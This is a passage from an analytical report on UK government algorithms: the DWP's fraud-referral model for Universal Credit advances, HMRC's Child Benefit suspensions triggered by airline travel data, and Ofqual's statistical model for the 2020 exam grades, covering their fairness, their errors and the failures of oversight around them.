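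The model may be unfair to non-UK nationals even if its hit rate is the same for both groups. A non-UK national with a legitimate request still appears to be more than twice as likely to face a check as a UK national with one. If fraud rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot give them the same hit rate, the same chance of a wrongful referral and the same share of fraud caught all at once. DWP would have to decide which of these matters most, and a claimant with a legitimate request would probably care most about the chance of a wrongful referral.

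### What the test can miss

The test relies on caseworkers being right, because DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral. But caseworkers can misjudge honest requests, and a claimant who struggles to find documents might look like a fraudster. If caseworkers are too suspicious of one group, that group's hit rate will look too high, which will hide over-referral. This could affect the result for non-UK nationals, whose paperwork may be less familiar to staff.

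Hiding the score from caseworkers reduces this risk, but they still know that some control has sent them the request, which may make them more suspicious of everybody. A later section covers how well human review works in general.

Unequal hit rates can also come from a model that scores everyone accurately. Suppose in the invented example that every score is correct and the threshold is just under 20% for both groups. Group A's referrals could be 30 requests with a 70% chance of fraud and 20 with a 20% chance, which gives 25 frauds. Group B's could be 20 requests with a 70% chance and 80 with a 20% chance, which gives 30. The hit rates are again 50% and 30%, but only because a larger share of group B's referrals are borderline. Comparing requests that scored just above the threshold would help rule this out, but DWP has published only group averages.

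Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act that DWP could test, because every claimant gives a date of birth. DWP analyses a characteristic only if it has answers for at least 70% of claimants, and too few of the people the model referred had completed the optional equality questionnaire. The assessment therefore contains nothing on race, sex or religion. DWP also cautions that being in a couple is not the same as being married, and that a reported illness may not count as a disability in law.

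Amnesty International argued in evidence to MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The 70% rule sensibly guards against misleading statistics, since people who skip the questionnaire may differ from those who complete it. But it leaves the department unable to show that the model treats most protected groups fairly, and repeating the analysis will not help unless more people answer.

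### Old patterns and retraining

A model trained on past referrals can repeat any imbalance in which requests staff chose to check. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 requests, including 40 frauds, and staff checked a random 10% of group A and 20% of group B. They would find about four frauds in A and eight in B. If analysts then labelled every unchecked request as legitimate, the model would rate group B as twice as risky. It would refer more requests from group B, staff would find more fraud there, and the next training set would repeat the pattern.

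Training only on checked requests would avoid the error in this case, because 4% of the checks in each group found fraud. It would not help if staff had chosen on a hunch whom to check. DWP's random checks of low-risk requests are a better safeguard, but the department withholds the details of its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses those checks to correct the model.

MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, raised this concern in 2023. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reported that officials admitted some bias in the fraud-detection AI they were developing and told the committee that the system was still at an early stage of learning.

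DWP retrains the model if its performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities, though it does not define a significant fall. In July 2025 it promised to retrain the model to match the risks of advances fraud more closely. This is consistent with concept drift, since fraudsters change their methods. But DWP has not published the model's performance year by year, and retraining would also be the remedy for a disparity that came from the original training data. Retraining would not help much if caseworkers' own decisions were skewed, because the model would learn from those decisions again.

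### What a delay costs

At least half of the people whose requests weren't flagged by any fraud control got their money the same day. For people whom the model flagged and a caseworker then approved, the median delay was one day, the same as for people flagged by other fraud checks.

The median does not show how long the longest waits were, and DWP has not published those or broken the delays down by group. It also leaves out people whom caseworkers wrongly refused and any who gave up when asked for more evidence. At a hit rate of 22%, the 7,000 refusals over three years would mean that about 25,000 legitimate requests were delayed. For most of these people the harm was probably a day's wait and some effort to find documents, which matters more to someone who has asked for an advance because they cannot buy food.

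The National Audit Office stressed that the burden of finding evidence falls disproportionately on groups that the model over-refers. Claimants are also unlikely to find out that the model referred them, because their caseworkers do not know either. Concealing the source of a referral makes the caseworker's review more independent, but it also makes the model harder to challenge.

### Whether the disparities are proportionate

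DWP justifies keeping the model by saying that fraudsters persist, a human decides every referred case and the delay is minimal. Checking everybody instead would put far more honest people through the process. The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate.

Critics question whether the benefits are large enough to justify the disparities. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the small savings cast doubt on the tool's proportionality. Trendall calculates that the 2,300 or so refusals a year are less than 0.2% of advances. That percentage is a weak argument by itself, because a good fraud control should stop few people if fraud is rare. The savings of about £1.5 million a year are a stronger argument, especially with no figure for costs.

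DWP is right that the model burdens fewer people than universal checks would. But DWP could also refer fewer older claimants and couples, whose referrals are least often correct, and it has not published an estimate of how much fraud it would then miss. Without that estimate, DWP has not shown that the current disparities are necessary, only that the model is better than checking everyone or checking at random.

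The critics have a stronger case on secrecy. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee told DWP to share its 2024 results, and the department did so in a private briefing that June. A month later it published the 2025 assessment with detailed ratios for each group, which suggests it could have released more, and sooner, without helping fraudsters. According to Big Brother Watch, DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reports that the committee also criticised government for making too little use of AI against fraud, while repeating its warning about opaque algorithms.

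### Developments in 2026

After the fairness assessment, DWP separately assessed the model's effectiveness. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) is about this second assessment. The letter is dated 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee published it on 3 September.

On 6 August the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK under the Brexit agreements, decided to take no further action over the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that DWP showed the IMA evidence, some of it classified, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage.

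Leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal treatment, because other details of a claim can vary with nationality. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often even though nationality was not an input. The IMA may have had good reasons for its conclusion, such as the equal hit rates or the short delay, but it did not explain in its published decision how it weighed the referral ratio. DWP has not published a separate figure for EU citizens.

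In October an MP asked for the number of claims that AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, and for the results by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave no referral figures and said that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That statement is consistent with the advances model only if a caseworker's review does not count as an investigation.

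DWP also has a model that flags cases for support rather than for checks. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers* describes how it identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so that staff can step in early. DWP estimates that the model keeps 715 more cases a month out of arrears. A wrong flag from this model is likely to harm a family less than a paused payment would.

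The next fraud and error model could affect people more seriously than the advances model, which usually delays a one-off payment by a day. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was trialling machine learning to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Review. In these reviews, staff ask for evidence, usually due within two weeks, and interview the claimant by phone. DWP can suspend payments if the claimant misses the deadline, so a wrong selection can put the claimant's regular income at risk.

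DWP had been selecting claims for these reviews automatically, by simple rules or at random. The National Audit Office found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, below DWP's expectation of 24%. At the 2023 committee hearing, an MP pointed out that reviews were finding errors at about 30%, the same rate as random sampling. A senior official replied that AI could raise that rate. The trial may show whether it can, since DWP already reviews some claims at random and could use them as a control group.

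The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objected that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The published figures for the advances model support this for older people and non-UK nationals, but in 2024–25 the model referred a much smaller share of people who reported an illness than of others. DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly.

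## Child Benefit: payments stopped on incomplete travel data

In autumn 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to about 23,800 families because airline records suggested that a parent had left the country and not returned. About 60% of these families turned out to be entitled to the money. HMRC selected the families by data matching, comparing two sets of records according to a fixed rule. The system used no machine learning, and drift did not cause the failure. HMRC had tested the matching in a 2024 pilot, which had weaknesses of its own, and then changed the process before using it on a larger scale.

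### How the matching worked

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants must normally live in the UK. After HMRC approves a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the family until the child is 16. A parent who moves abroad without telling HMRC can therefore keep receiving payments for years. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC estimates that fraud and error of all kinds cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit.

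Airlines must send passenger details to the Home Office, which runs the UK's borders, before an international flight. These records show that someone intended to travel. If a passenger misses the flight or cancels at the last minute, the record can still look like a departure. The UK does not currently collect border-control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not contain its records of people arriving. The matching therefore depended on finding a return flight in the same airline data.

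The process had five steps:

1. HMRC sent the Home Office the names, National Insurance numbers, dates of birth and addresses of Child Benefit claimants.
2. The Home Office compared them with its airline data and sent back the claimants who appeared to have been out of the UK for at least 12 weeks.
3. HMRC dropped some of these matches after quick checks, for example because the claimant had died or no longer received the benefit.
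4. HMRC opened an enquiry into each remaining match. It stopped the payments at once and wrote to the claimant, who had a month to prove that they lived in the UK.
5. Staff considered the evidence and either restored the payments or ended the claim. They also ended it if the claimant did not reply.

The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish residence on its own. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore looked up the matches in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax. If a claimant had a UK job during or after the supposed absence, HMRC dropped the match and kept paying. The check took some judgement, because payroll records can include company pensions and salaries from international employers paid to people living abroad. The check could not help self-employed claimants, whom PAYE does not cover.

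### The 2024 pilot

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got 4,262 matches back. The payroll check removed 527 and other checks removed 79. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of those claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments, and that a full programme would save about £14 for every £1 spent.

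These results were good evidence that HMRC could use travel data to find people who had left the UK. The 2,245 ineligible claimants made up only 1.1% of the sample, so random checks would rarely have found one. But HMRC found an ineligible claimant in more than half of the matches it investigated.

The pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families, 39% of those who faced an enquiry. HMRC took the high rate of ineligible claims as support for stopping payments immediately. But a 61% chance that someone is ineligible is a much better reason to send a letter than to stop their money before they can reply. Immediate suspension was a design defect, and a larger rollout alone would have harmed thousands of eligible families.

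### What HMRC changed before the rollout

HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, when a claimant might already have gone weeks without payment. It had planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, a benefit that was closing, but they were not available in time. HMRC hired temporary staff instead and judged the check too complicated for them to do at the start. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, described the move differently to MPs, as an attempt to streamline the process as it grew (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

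The letter to people who had flown to the European Economic Area (EEA) grew from six pages to 14, with more than 70 questions. The pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information about claimants who might keep Child Benefit while living in Europe, under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU. But HMRC sent the long form, without testing it first, to everyone with an apparent absence in the EEA, including British citizens who had taken a short holiday there. It cannot say how many people received the form, but believes they were the majority.

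The look-back period also grew, from 12 months of travel data to five years. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had begun. The proportion of claims that produced a match was about the same as in the pilot, so nothing seemed wrong.

The match rate was the wrong figure to rely on because it shows how many claimants the rule picks out, but not how old their flights are or whether they have really left the UK. A steady rate should have looked odd, since a longer look-back period would normally produce more matches. A simple count of matches by year of travel would have revealed the change before HMRC sent any letters.

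Old flights are weaker evidence than recent ones, since a parent who moved abroad four years ago has had time to come back. The longer look-back also made HMRC more likely to question claims for children who were not yet born when the parent was supposedly away. Like the other two, this was a process change. It resembles data shift because HMRC was now working with different data, but travel patterns had not changed.

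### The effect on families

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week until mid-September 2025, then increased the number to a peak of 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October. It had become aware of the problem around mid-October, before this peak. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October.

The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* described a Tesco employee from Staines who had taken his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying both ways through Heathrow. Two years later HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return. Another family had flown from London to France and come home by ferry, so airline data did not include their return. A Devon father lost his payments after a short trip to Ireland for his sister's funeral. HMRC told him that restoring them could take up to ten weeks after it received his documents.

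Some people had not travelled. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* reported that HMRC stopped one woman's payments over a holiday in Portugal that she had missed because of a serious illness. She had worked for the same company for 30 years, so a payroll check would probably have cleared her. A lecturer on the Isle of Wight lost her payments over a work trip to Mexico that had been postponed. The payroll check would not have helped her because she was self-employed. She sent HMRC her bank statements and medical records to prove that she lived in the UK.

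The trips to Vienna, Portugal and Mexico all took place at least 17 months before HMRC's letters, so the pilot's shorter look-back of 12 months would probably have excluded them.

The matching worked especially badly in Northern Ireland. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy from Belfast and came home through Dublin. The UK has no passport checks on the land border with Ireland, so the Home Office had no record of her return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found that 744 (90%) were eligible, according to a September letter to MPs (Marks, 2026).

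A senior HMRC official told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few for the problem to become apparent. The small number only partly explains why the problem was missed. The pilot's payroll check would have removed some of the eligible people, but an error rate anywhere near 90% would stand out among 140 cases if somebody looked at the Northern Ireland cases separately.

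At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so ten weeks without payment would leave it about £450 short. HMRC backdated the money once it confirmed a family was eligible. It had done so for 76% of eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left roughly 1,000 waiting into the new year. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long people waited on average.

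By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. The total is a poor measure of how many families suffered, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and parents who had just spent weeks proving where they lived may not have wanted to fill in another form. HMRC nonetheless cites the small amount, along with a low number of complaints, in its account of how claimants experienced the process.

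### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

In the pilot, the payroll check removed people before HMRC opened an enquiry, but in the rollout it cleared them afterwards. The National Audit Office therefore compared all the matches HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check cleared. The rollout figures are for April 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
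| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments stopped | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Payments stopped, then claimant cleared | 1,411 | 14,156 |

The share of matches that were ineligible fell from 54% to 38%. Moving the payroll check does not explain the fall, because both figures include the people the check cleared. Because of the move, 5,327 people lost payments that they would probably have kept under the pilot's process. Doing the check first would not have protected the other 8,829 eligible people, because it did not clear them.

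The split between those two groups may be less reliable than the total. A Treasury minister told Parliament in January 2026 that HMRC could not completely separate the people it had cleared through payroll records from those who had sent evidence (Tomlinson, *Child Benefit*, 2026).

HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents once the problems emerged. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made it easier to pass. In the rollout, HMRC also used a simpler payroll check that favoured claimants. Both changes may have cleared some people who really had left. The longer look-back could also have lowered the rate, and HMRC could test this by comparing results for flights in the previous 12 months with those for older flights.

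The 38% may also include people who were entitled to the benefit. HMRC ends a claim if the claimant does not reply, and in January Marks told MPs that it treated people who had not responded to calls or letters as having left the country. Many of them probably had, but a parent who had moved house within the UK, or who could not face a 14-page form, would look the same in HMRC's records. Councils' Housing Benefit reviews had a similar problem with claimants who did not reply.

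### Why the published figures differ

Newspapers and MPs have given very different figures for how many families wrongly lost payments, mostly because the counts were taken on different dates.

| Position at | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 3,673 | not given | not given |
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 | not given | not given |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
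| 13 March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

HMRC gave the 2025 figures to Parliament before it had finished checking them. The March figures come from a letter by Marks, which Beyond the Vote summarised in *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The April row is the National Audit Office's count, and Marks supplied the July figures.

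In October, HMRC had only just begun to decide cases. It then cleared eligible people much faster than it ruled others ineligible, because eligible people tended to reply, and HMRC had to wait for deadlines to pass before ending the claims of those who did not. By the end of December, it had found 71% of families eligible and only 5% ineligible, which made the results look much worse than they later proved to be.

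The December figure for eligible families was also wrong, because HMRC had included people whose cases it had screened but never opened. The corrected figure is 12,800. HMRC had also undercounted the people affected in Northern Ireland, first reporting 346.

The National Audit Office's figure for ineligible claims in April is lower than HMRC's because the Office counted 507 cases that HMRC had reopened as still undecided. In a press notice, it also said that "over 8000" eligible claimants had lost their payments without warning. That number appears to leave out people whose payments HMRC stopped but whom the payroll check later cleared. The best estimate of the total including them is about 14,400.

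In November 2025 HMRC reported that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found ineligible claims, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). The later figure is 61%. Successful challenges probably explain the difference, since The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of HMRC's findings of ineligibility in the pilot were later overturned. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 71%.

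HMRC overestimated how accurate the suspensions would be. It said in autumn 2025 that it was confident most of them were accurate, and an internal document obtained by The Detail predicted that 64% of the claims would prove ineligible. By July 2026 the actual figure was 39%.

### The failure of oversight

HMRC's internal auditors reported in December 2025 that no senior official was in charge of the programme and no committee was responsible for approving its move from pilot to normal operation. At a workshop in May 2025, operational, analytical and policy staff had agreed to move the payroll check and lengthen the form. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the staff had felt empowered to make such decisions. They did not formally assess the risks or consult HMRC's customer service specialists about the letters.

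A cross-government board that reviews data sharing also missed the changes. HMRC asked the board in June 2025 to support a wider rollout, and final approval came in July, two months after the workshop. HMRC did not mention the changes because it considered its internal process outside the board's remit. No rule required HMRC to report them, though the board says it would expect to hear about major changes. The board therefore relied on results from a process that HMRC no longer intended to use.

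HMRC measured the number of eligible and ineligible claims and the losses prevented, and had no direct measure of what the process was like for claimants. It monitored complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, and these did not rise. But the enquiries affected only about 0.3% of families receiving the benefit, so even a serious problem might have made little difference to the total number of complaints.

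Phone calls were a better signal. In the week beginning 22 September, HMRC handled calls equal to 8% of its open enquiries. The figure rose to 13% the following week and reached 19% by early November.

A small sample could have revealed the missing payroll check even earlier. HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September, just before it scaled up. If the payroll check would have cleared 22% of them, as it did across the whole rollout, looking up a random 200 in payroll records would have found about 44 people with UK jobs. A few experienced staff could have done this without any replies from claimants.

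### HMRC's defence and the auditor's view

HMRC maintains that it made no automated decisions, because staff opened the enquiries, suspended the payments and judged the evidence. Staff did decide whether to end a claim. But when they suspended payments, they had little to consider beyond the travel record and a few basic checks, so the travel-data match largely determined whose payments were suspended. A later section covers what data protection law requires of human review.

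Before the rollout, HMRC assessed that its enquiries would affect fewer than 1% of Child Benefit recipients and place only a small administrative burden on those who were eligible. It thought this better than asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically. That is a reasonable argument for targeted checks, but it does not justify stopping payments first. HMRC could have written to the same people and kept paying them while it waited for their replies.

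HMRC also points out that it began to put things right within two to four weeks. It carried out the payroll checks it had skipped, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It apologised, let people confirm their eligibility by phone and gave them four more weeks to respond.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The estimated saving is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or almost three years of benefit for a family with two children. The total therefore depends heavily on how many years of wrong payments HMRC counts for each claim. In June 2026 HMRC had not yet worked out the cost of resolving the problems.

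The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying new ways to find fraud and error while controlling the risks better. It advised HMRC to reassess any programme when the planned staff are not available, and to measure claimants' experience as well as savings. The pilot supports trying new methods, because the travel data made it much easier to find ineligible claims.

Privacy International, a campaign group, told The Detail that the scheme was "function creep", in which a government collects data for one purpose and gradually uses it for others. A former chief inspector of borders said that poor Home Office records had come up repeatedly in his reports. The National Audit Office did not assess the quality of the travel data, so it is unclear how often the records are wrong, as they seem to have been for the family who flew home to Heathrow.

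### The restart in 2026

HMRC resumed the enquiries in March 2026. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments, and another month before it makes a decision. HMRC does the payroll check first and asks for two types of evidence instead of four. It no longer asks for letters from schools and GPs. The travel data includes ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. HMRC also excludes cases where the child was born after the parent's absence, and sends the 70-question form only to people who may be entitled under the withdrawal agreement.

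Northern Ireland may still be a weak point. HMRC excludes claimants there from the checks if they left the UK through the Republic of Ireland. It initially also excluded those who had travelled elsewhere, but brought them back in from April because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to that in the rest of the UK. A parent who flies from Belfast to Italy and returns through Dublin would apparently still have no record of coming home, but she would have a chance to explain before losing any money.

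HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from late April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100, so the pace must have risen well above 100 a week. It has since made the work part of its normal operations.

By then, HMRC had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible. The rate in the first rollout was 39%, but it would also have been about half without the people whom the payroll check would now remove before an enquiry. So although Marks compares the new rate favourably with the 39%, the matches have not clearly improved, and the rate is still below the pilot's 61%. It may rise, because ineligible cases usually take longer to close.

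DWP is also considering how it could use travel data. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* announced the department's first notice requiring banks to flag benefit claimants who may have stayed abroad too long.

Marks now expects HMRC to save less than the £350 million over five years that it originally forecast. To limit the shortfall, HMRC and the Home Office are considering a longer period for identifying people who may have left the UK. HMRC failed to notice a similar change in 2025. This time it plans to exclude absences from before the Child Benefit award and avoid investigating the same people twice. It already has results from thousands of matches based on five years of travel data, which it could use to find out how quickly a flight record stops being good evidence that someone has left.

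## The 2020 exam grades: a model that assumed schools do not change

The pandemic stopped pupils in England from sitting their A-levels in 2020, so in August exam boards issued grades calculated by a statistical model. A-levels, usually taken at 18, are the main route into university. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had designed the model, which set 39% of grades below the teachers' assessments. Ofqual withdrew the calculated A-level grades four days after the boards issued them. It also withdrew the calculated grades for GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, before those results came out.

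The model used conventional statistics, not machine learning. Its main fault was that, by design, a school's past results limited the grades its current pupils could get. Ofqual used the model for only one set of results, so it had no time to drift.

### How Ofqual calculated the grades

The government cancelled the exams on 18 March 2020. Two weeks later the education secretary directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual set out the method in a technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

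Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject, and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual trusted the ranks more than the grades. Earlier research had found that about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. But predicted and actual grades were fairly closely correlated (0.76 to 0.85), which suggested that teachers were better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades. For most large classes, the model used the ranks but not the teachers' grades.

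For an A-level class, the calculation had five steps:

1. Work out what share of the school's pupils got each grade or better in that subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Use national data to predict how those earlier pupils should have done, given their GCSE results, and make the same prediction for the 2020 class.
3. Adjust the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions.
4. Give out the resulting number of each grade in order of the teachers' ranking.
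5. Move the grade boundaries nationally so that each subject's results fit a national prediction, which changes the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

The third step uses this formula for each grade:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of earlier pupils who got that grade or better, p is the share national data would have predicted for them, and q is the predicted share for the 2020 class. The factor r reduces the adjustment if some pupils have no GCSE record. In Ofqual's worked example, 74.2% of a school's earlier pupils got a C or better. The national prediction was 62.6% for them and 68.1% for the 2020 class, and r was 0.89, so the school's adjusted share was 79.1%.

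A pupil's own GCSE results affected only how many of each grade the class could receive. In the same example, the pupil ranked last of 35 fails at the fourth step, largely because 4 of the school's 89 earlier pupils had failed.

The calculation for GCSE grades was much the same, but it used primary school test results instead of GCSE results and, for most subjects, only one or two years of past results.

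### A class of 20 in an improving school

Suppose a school has entered 20 pupils a year for A-level history. In September 2018 an excellent new teacher takes over the class due to sit the exam in 2020. The pupils have the same GCSE results as earlier classes, so the two national predictions are equal and the model repeats the school's old results.

| Grade | Earlier pupils, 2017–19 | Grades from the model, 2020 | Grades the class would have earned |
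|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Even if the teacher ranks everyone perfectly, 15 of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than they would have earned. The pupils ranked second and third deserve an A*, but there is only one to give out. The grades would have been the same if the teacher had put all three top pupils down for an A*. Yet every pupil is within one grade of the right grade, so the class would score 100% on the accuracy measure that Ofqual emphasised.

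Stronger GCSE results would have raised the limit. If they had added five percentage points to the predicted share of A*s, the class would have got two. But the model could not detect better teaching after age 16.

This can happen even at a school that is not improving. If 10% of a school's pupils earn an A* in the long run, a class of 20 will have four or more A* pupils about one year in eight by chance alone, but the model would normally allow only two.

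### The exception for small classes

Past results say very little about a class of four, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades when numbers were small. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in 2020 and the total number in the earlier years:

H = 2 / (1/n₂₀₂₀ + 1/n_past)

If H was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone set how many pupils got each grade. In between, Ofqual blended the two. For an A-level class that had stayed the same size for four years, H was 1.5 times the class size. A class of three therefore got its teacher's grades, a class of eight got a blend with 30% of the weight on the teacher's grades, and in a class of ten or more the teacher's grades had no weight.

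This was statistically sound, because four pupils are too few to show whether a teacher is generous or the class is unusually good. But teachers' grades were higher on average, so the exception favoured small classes. In A-level music, 69% of schools kept their teachers' grades and 3% had the full model applied. In maths the figures were 9% and 71%. The share of grades at A or above exceeded the national prediction by 17.5 percentage points in music and 19.7 in Latin, compared with 0.4 in maths.

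The model probably also favoured some types of school. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent (fee-paying) schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Smaller classes are a likely reason, though some of the independent schools' rise may have been ordinary fluctuation, because their share had fallen by 1.9 points the year before.

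Ofqual considered offsetting the additional high grades to keep national results level. It decided against this because pupils in large classes would have been graded more harshly to make up for the generous grades elsewhere.

### The tests on 2019 results

Ofqual tested 11 approaches by using data from earlier years to predict the 2019 grades, then comparing the predictions with the real grades. The approach it chose was among the most accurate and was simpler to run than most of the others, but its accuracy varied widely by subject.

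| A-level subject | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 68% | 99% |
| Biology | 65% | 98% |
| Maths | 61% | 96% |
| French | 50% | 92% |
| Music | 47% | 92% |
| German | 42% | 87% |
| Italian | 27% | 75% |

In tests at GCSE, the model got about three-quarters of English language grades exactly right, but only 34% of dance grades. The figures for the less popular subjects are less alarming than they look, because the tests left out the exception for small classes.

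Ofqual emphasised that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model was within one grade for more than 90% of pupils. That figure excludes schools with fewer than ten entrants in a subject, and falls to 41 of 55 when they are included. Being within one grade is also an easy test to pass. A model that gave every A-level entrant in England a B in 2019 would have been within one grade 68% of the time and exactly right 26% of the time.

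A more serious problem is that Ofqual's tests used rankings based on pupils' actual 2019 marks. In 2020, teachers had to rank pupils without exam marks. The tests therefore measured how well the model predicted the number of each grade in a class, but not how well the whole process graded individual pupils. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings. It could have made the tests more realistic by adding errors to the 2019 rankings, in line with research on teachers' predictions, and measuring how far accuracy fell.

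### Results day, appeals and the withdrawal

Schools could not check the model beforehand. In its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020), Ofqual said it would hold back the model's precise details until results day so that no school could work out its grades early. It did publish a film and a factsheet about the general approach.

The A-level results came out on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by a single grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. Even one grade can matter a great deal, because university offers usually depend on particular grades.

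Pupils had few ways to object. According to Ofqual's guide for pupils and parents, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), they could not challenge the grade or rank their teachers had given them. A school could appeal if an exam board had used the wrong data or made a mistake, or if it could show that its earlier pupils were a poor guide to the current ones. A pupil who was better than the school's record suggested had to rely on the school to make that case, or sit an exam in the autumn, after most university courses had begun.

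After widespread protests, Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August with the government's support. Pupils got the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms. GCSE pupils received their results on the same basis on 20 August.

### What the official review covered

No independent statistical regulator had approved the model. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics, said in August that its role did not include regulating how public bodies use models in their operations. The Royal Statistical Society (2020), the professional body for statisticians, still formally asked it on 14 August to review the grading models.

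It agreed and published *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* in March 2021. The review covered all four UK nations, whose regulators had combined teachers' grades, rankings and past attainment in broadly similar ways. The Royal Statistical Society welcomed the review, noting that the regulators had abandoned their algorithms because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results.

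The review covered how to develop models that the public can trust. It did not examine the effects on individual pupils or whether using a model was the right policy, so it does not settle whether the grades were fair. The Office for Statistics Regulation also worried that public bodies would now avoid useful models for fear of a backlash.

### Why past results were a poor guide

Ofqual's model treated a school's results from 2017 to 2019 as a guide to 2020, after allowing for differences in prior attainment. Where a school had changed, the same GCSE results could lead to different A-level grades than before. That resembles concept drift, but the change happened before the model's only use. Monitoring could not have detected it because there were no exam results to compare with the calculated grades.

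Ofqual knew that some schools were improving and considered building their trends into the model. It decided not to because few trends lasted. In 2015 and 2016, 90% of schools had stable GCSE results, and only 0.8% improved by more than the national average change in both years.

This is a good argument against assuming that an improving school will keep improving, but it gives less support for assuming that a particular A-level class will repeat the results of earlier ones. The figures are for GCSEs, and results in small A-level classes vary more from year to year. Also, a school that improved sharply once and then stayed at its new level would not count as improving in both years.

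The process also lacked a check on individual cases before results day. Exam boards could have asked for coursework or mock exam results when the model lowered a pupil's result by two or more grades, or when a pupil was ranked top at a school with no recent top grades. The 25,000 largest reductions would have been a lot to review in the two months after teachers submitted their grades, but they were only 3.5% of all grades.

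### National standards and individual pupils

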